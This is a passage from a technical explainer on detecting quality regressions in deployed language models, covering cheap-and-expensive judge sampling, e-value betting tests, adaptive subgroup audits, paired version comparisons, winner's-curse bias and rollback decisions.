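A two-stage design checks all the traffic with a cheap signal, then labels responses from the slices that look worst. Li built a monitor in which a cheap judge scores every response and a judge that costs eight times as much per call scores a sample. The monitor keeps separate evidence for each topic. It detected a drop planted in one topic at 21% to 43% of the cost of using the expensive judge throughout. A monitor that pooled the topics never detected a mild drop in one topic, even when the expensive judge scored 30% of responses.

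One version of the monitor uses the expensive judge more often where evidence is building up. If W is the evidence against a slice so far and b is the alarm threshold, it scores the next response with probability

π₀ + (1 − π₀) × W / b,

where π₀ is a minimum rate. This costs little while nothing is wrong, but detection takes longer.

Li planted the drop in responses that the cheap judge overrated, so the judge's scores alone did not reveal it. An operator who labels responses only where those scores show a problem would miss such a regression. Reserving some labels for randomly chosen responses reduces this risk.

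The labelled responses should also come from new requests in the suspected slices, so that they serve as a holdout. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* that ordinary two-stage tests work only if the screening result is independent of the final test, or if we know exactly how the two are related.

Their own method works however the judge's estimate and the e-value from labels are related. Let F be the judge's rough estimate of the evidence against a slice, and E the e-value that labels would give. The operator chooses γ between 0 and 1, then labels the slice with probability 1 − γ/F, or never if F is below γ. A labelled slice gets the value (1 − γ) × E and an unlabelled one keeps F. In a healthy slice, the expected value is at most γ + (1 − γ) = 1, so the result is a valid e-value even if the judge is badly wrong. With γ =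 0.5, a slice with F = 10 has a 95% chance of being labelled and a slice with F = 1 has a 50% chance. *Active Hypothesis Testing under Computational Budgets* (Kuang, Gang and Xia, 2025) extends the method so that the number of slices labelled matches a fixed budget exactly.

Predicted scores remain useful once some responses have been labelled. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) combines predictions for every case with corrections from the labelled ones. In a test on a deployed prediction model, this approach detected a change in quality from a few scattered labels, while a method that used only the labels did not.

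### How to divide 1,000 labels

Suppose the operator in the running example can obtain 1,000 labels. The judge has the sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 80% assumed earlier, so the 20-point drop appears as a 14-point drop. The affected slice is among the 50 slices with the largest apparent drops about 81% of the time, and among the top ten about 61%. The operator labels new requests and compares each slice's failure rate with its known baseline of 10%, correcting for the number of slices.

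| How the operator spends the labels | Average number of labels in the affected slice | Chance of confirming the regression |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all requests | 1 | almost 0 |
| One request from each of the 1,000 slices | 1 | almost 0 |
| 20 requests from each of the 50 worst-looking slices | 16 | 18% |
| 100 requests from each of the ten worst-looking slices | 61 | 60% |
| Adaptive sampling of the 50 worst-looking slices | 32 | about 70% |

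A random sample contains no affected requests 37% of the time. Stratified sampling, which takes a set number of requests from each slice, guarantees at least one, but a single failure doesn't confirm a regression when 10% of unaffected responses also fail.

The adaptive rule uses the bet from the section on monitoring, in which a failure multiplies the evidence against a slice by 3 and a success multiplies it by 7/9. The operator gives up on a slice when its evidence falls below 1/6 and confirms a regression when it reaches 1,000, which is 50 slices divided by 5%. The operator uses about 17 labels on a healthy slice before giving up on it, so the whole search takes about 850 labels on average. Because each slice needs fewer labels, the operator can start with 50 slices instead of ten and is less likely to miss the affected slice during screening.

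Much of the research on sampling aims instead to estimate a model's average score precisely. Neyman allocation, the standard solution, gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its scores. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimated the standard deviations from a smaller model's uncertainty and used an average of 22.9% fewer labels than random sampling. Neyman allocation does little to help find a rare regression, however. In the running example, the standard deviation is 0.46 in the affected slice and 0.30 elsewhere, so even a perfect Neyman allocation would give the slice only about 1.5 of the 1,000 labels.

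*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with a simple method for estimating an average: grouping responses by automatic score, sampling each group in proportion to its size, and averaging the human labels. Also using the scores to correct the result reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5% in its main tests. But *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) found that proportional sampling can do worse than random sampling when a small number of labels is spread over many groups.

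### An audit that chooses its next case

The adaptive rule above needs a list of slices. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, remove this requirement. Their auditor, who can be a person or a program, decides after each label what kind of request to label next and when to stop. The audit tests two hypotheses:

- The model's null: every subgroup with a share of at least ε has a success rate of at least q.
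- The auditor's null: within a budget of m labels, the auditor's strategy will settle on subgroups with a success rate below q.

Evidence against the model's null shows that a failing subgroup exists, while evidence against the auditor's null means that the model has passed this particular audit.

The simplest test of the model's null is a bet that the chosen subgroup has a success rate of q − δ. After each label, the auditor multiplies the evidence by

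P(label if the success rate is q − δ) / P(label if the success rate is q).

Suppose q is 85% and the auditor bets on 60%. A failure multiplies the evidence by 0.40/0.15 = 2.67, and a success multiplies it by 0.60/0.85 = 0.71. The evidence is an e-process, so the auditor can stop as soon as it reaches 20 and still have at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Label | Subgroup the auditor chose | Result | Evidence |
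|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Medical questions | Success | 0.71 |
| 2 | Legal summaries | Failure | 1.88 |
| 3 | Legal summaries | Success | 1.33 |
| 4 | Long legal summaries | Failure | 3.54 |
| 5 | Long legal summaries | Failure | 9.45 |
| 6 | Long legal summaries | Success | 6.67 |
| 7 | Long legal summaries | Failure | 17.8 |
| 8 | Long legal summaries | Failure | 47.4 |

The auditor can switch subgroups and keep the evidence gathered so far because the null hypothesis covers all of them. If every subgroup succeeds at least 85% of the time, no choice of subgroup makes the bet profitable on average. The final value shows that at least one subgroup is below 85%, most likely long legal summaries.

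This was a lucky run. If long legal summaries succeed 60% of the time, the evidence takes about 16 labels on average to reach 20. At 70%, it takes about 60 labels. To avoid fixing the bet in advance, Zhou and colleagues also tested a version that learns the likely failure rate from earlier labels. Another version spreads the stake over many possible starting times, so that labels used while the auditor is still learning reduce the evidence less.

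### How many labels the audits needed

Zhou and colleagues first used 448 graduate-level science questions with simulated scores. In three of the four settings, they lowered the success rate on chemistry questions and kept biology and physics at 85% or above. In the most severe case, the chemistry success rate was between 25% and 40%. After each label, the automated auditor retrained a small set of neural networks to predict which questions the model would get wrong. It could label up to 250 questions.

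The most successful version combined a learned failure rate with many starting times. Auditors that followed a fixed sampling plan did much worse. An "oracle" auditor that was given the failing subgroup in advance could finish with as few as 15 to 25 labels, so the small label counts depend on a good guess about where to look. Chemistry made up 42% of the questions, and no subgroup with a share below 5% counted as a failure, whereas the affected slice in the running example has a share of 0.1%.

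A second experiment used real errors from a language model that had extracted information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from 81 clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. With q set to 83%, the same version of the test had the highest power among those without prior knowledge of the weak categories. The auditor had no access to category labels but still chose cases from the less accurate categories more often. A test on bird photographs with simulated scores showed similar patterns.

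### What a passed audit shows

To test the auditor's null, the auditor bets the other way, that the success rate is above q. The bets start at label m, because Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance before then. With q at 85% and a bet that the rate is 95%, each success multiplies the evidence by 1.12 and each failure divides it by 3, so 27 successes in a row are enough for a pass. If m is 40, the earliest possible pass is at label 66.

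A pass shows that the model has no failing subgroup only if the search strategy would have found one. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows, if the strategy eventually settles on a failing subgroup whenever one exists. Otherwise, the model may pass only because the search was weak. In the chemistry experiment, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed models that did have a failing subgroup. In the running example, 40 randomly chosen requests have only a 4% chance of including any from the affected slice.

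To check a search strategy, an operator can plant failures, as with slice discovery. The result applies only to failures like the planted ones.

### Testing against an earlier version

The audit compares success rates with a fixed threshold, q, so it can raise an alarm when there is no regression and miss a regression when there is one. If q is 85%, the audit counts a subgroup that has always succeeded 80% of the time as a failure, but not one that has fallen from 98% to 88%.

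To test for a regression, the auditor needs to run both versions on each chosen prompt and bet on the flips, which are the prompts where one version does well and the other does badly. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses such a bet to decide whether an AI agent should adopt a change to its own instructions. Reversing the bet gives a regression test. Each bad flip, where the new version does worse, multiplies the evidence of a regression by 1.5, and each good flip multiplies it by 0.5. Prompts on which the versions agree leave it unchanged. The null hypothesis becomes that bad flips do not outnumber good ones on average in any sufficiently large subgroup, so the auditor can still move between subgroups during the test.

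Eight bad flips in a row raise the evidence to 25.6, which is enough for an alarm. In the affected slice, with the normal flip rate of 3% assumed earlier, the test needs about 40 prompts on average. Being able to stop at any time makes the test less likely to reach a decision than one with a fixed sample size. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, a test of this kind left five of nine pairs of neighbouring models on a leaderboard undecided, while a fixed-size test left four.

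To ignore drops below a tolerance τ, the auditor can instead multiply the evidence by 1 + λ(D − τ), where D is 1 for a bad flip, −1 for a good one and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.5 and τ = 0.05 (5 points), each prompt without a flip multiplies the evidence by 0.975. The test then needs about 57 prompts in the affected slice instead of 40.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) saves labels by sending people only the prompts on which the two versions give different answers. If the versions could differ on less than 1% of traffic, the average score can't have fallen by more than 1 point, so no labels are needed. At that tolerance, 56% of acceptable updates passed without labels. Updates with more disagreement took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labelled every response. The method can also test known slices separately. In 72 audits with eight slices each, it found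 89% of the planted regressions and raised three false alarms.

These tests used classifiers, and two versions of a classifier often give the same answer. Two versions of a chatbot rarely write the same text, so almost every prompt would count as a disagreement. Balachandran also excludes open-ended responses and unknown subgroups from the guarantee. The operator has to decide whether to label a prompt before learning how the responses turned out, so adding prompts to the sample because users complained about the answers would bias the result.

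### Why the first measured drop is too large

A slice is usually suspected because its measured drop was unusually large, and chance failures help make a drop look large. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, describe this "winner's curse" in A/B tests, where the version with the best result tends to do worse after release than it did in the test.

The bias is greatest for small drops. In the running example, a slice passes a Bonferroni test only if its measured drop is at least 16.5 points. The table gives the average measured drop among affected slices that pass.

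| True drop | Chance of passing | Average measured drop if the slice passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 74% | 22 points |
| 10 points | 10% | 19 points |
| 5 points | 0.7% | 18 points |

A measured drop of 19 points is therefore weak evidence of whether the true drop is 10 points or 20. Ordinary confidence intervals don't solve the problem. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) explains that if researchers calculate an interval for the most extreme subgroup in a medical trial as though they had chosen that subgroup in advance, the interval contains the true effect too rarely.

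Statistical corrections exist, but no single method was best in every setting in Berman and colleagues' simulations. Using new data is simpler. If the operator keeps the slice's definition fixed and replays 100 new prompts from it on both versions, the measured drop is unbiased, with a standard error of about 4.4 points for a true drop of 20 points.

The operator has to fix the number of prompts for this estimate in advance. A betting test stops just after a run of failures, so the failure rate measured at that point is also too high. In the worked example, five of the eight labelled responses had failed, although the bet was on a failure rate of 40%. The operator should also report the new estimate whatever it turns out to be, because reporting it only when it is significant would bring the bias back.

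### From alarm to decision

The operator first collects new prompts that fit the slice's definition, which can take days for a rare slice. Writing or generating prompts is faster, but Zhou and colleagues warn that the results then reflect the generator's mix of prompts, which may differ from real traffic.

Both versions then answer these prompts in the same environment, and people label the responses without knowing which version wrote them. A drop in this comparison suggests that the model or its instructions caused it. If the drop appears only in live traffic, the cause may be a change in the mix of requests, a faulty server or something that builds up over a session. The operator can investigate these by comparing live requests across servers and replaying whole sessions.

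If a judge raised the alarm, the operator also has to check whether the judge has changed. Li's monitor attributes an alarm to the judge if the scores of its fixed, human-labelled responses shift before the alarm or within a set period after it. The monitor has to rescore these responses often enough. In one test with a simulated change of judge, it wrongly attributed 48 of 60 alarms to the product when it rescored one of 50 fixed responses after every 20 live ones. With 200 fixed responses and one rescored after every five live ones, it wrongly attributed none. If the judge and the product change together, the monitor attributes the alarm only to the judge, so the operator has to repeat the comparison with reliable scores.

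If the judge has changed, Zhang and Yang recommend recalibrating its scores only if they have all moved by a similar amount. If the ranking of responses has changed, the operator should rescore the old responses with the new judge. If the judge no longer distinguishes good responses from bad ones, the operator should not use its scores. *PromptOps* (2026) notes that even an unchanged judge may stop agreeing with people when users or the application's policies change. The human labels on the new prompts can reveal this.

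Once the drop is confirmed, the operator can narrow the slice by comparing flips across servers, prompt lengths and software versions. If 20 extra failures among 100 legal summaries all come from the 30 longest, the drop among those is 67 points, which gives engineers a better lead on the cause. The operator has again picked a slice because of its results, so the narrower slice needs its own check on new prompts. Neighbouring slices are also worth testing, because the regression may extend beyond the slice where it was first suspected.

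A full rollback fixes the affected slice but also removes any improvements elsewhere. Suppose the update in the running example had raised the success rate of the other slices by 0.1 percentage points. For every 100,000 requests, a rollback would then prevent 20 failures and cause about 100. The rollback could still be right if the 20 failures were dangerous. Sending only the affected requests to the old version avoids the trade-off, if the system can identify them in time.

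Requests that arrive after a rollback should show whether the slice has recovered. The right comparison is with the drop measured on the new prompts, because a comparison with the figure that raised the alarm would probably show an improvement even if the rollback had done nothing.
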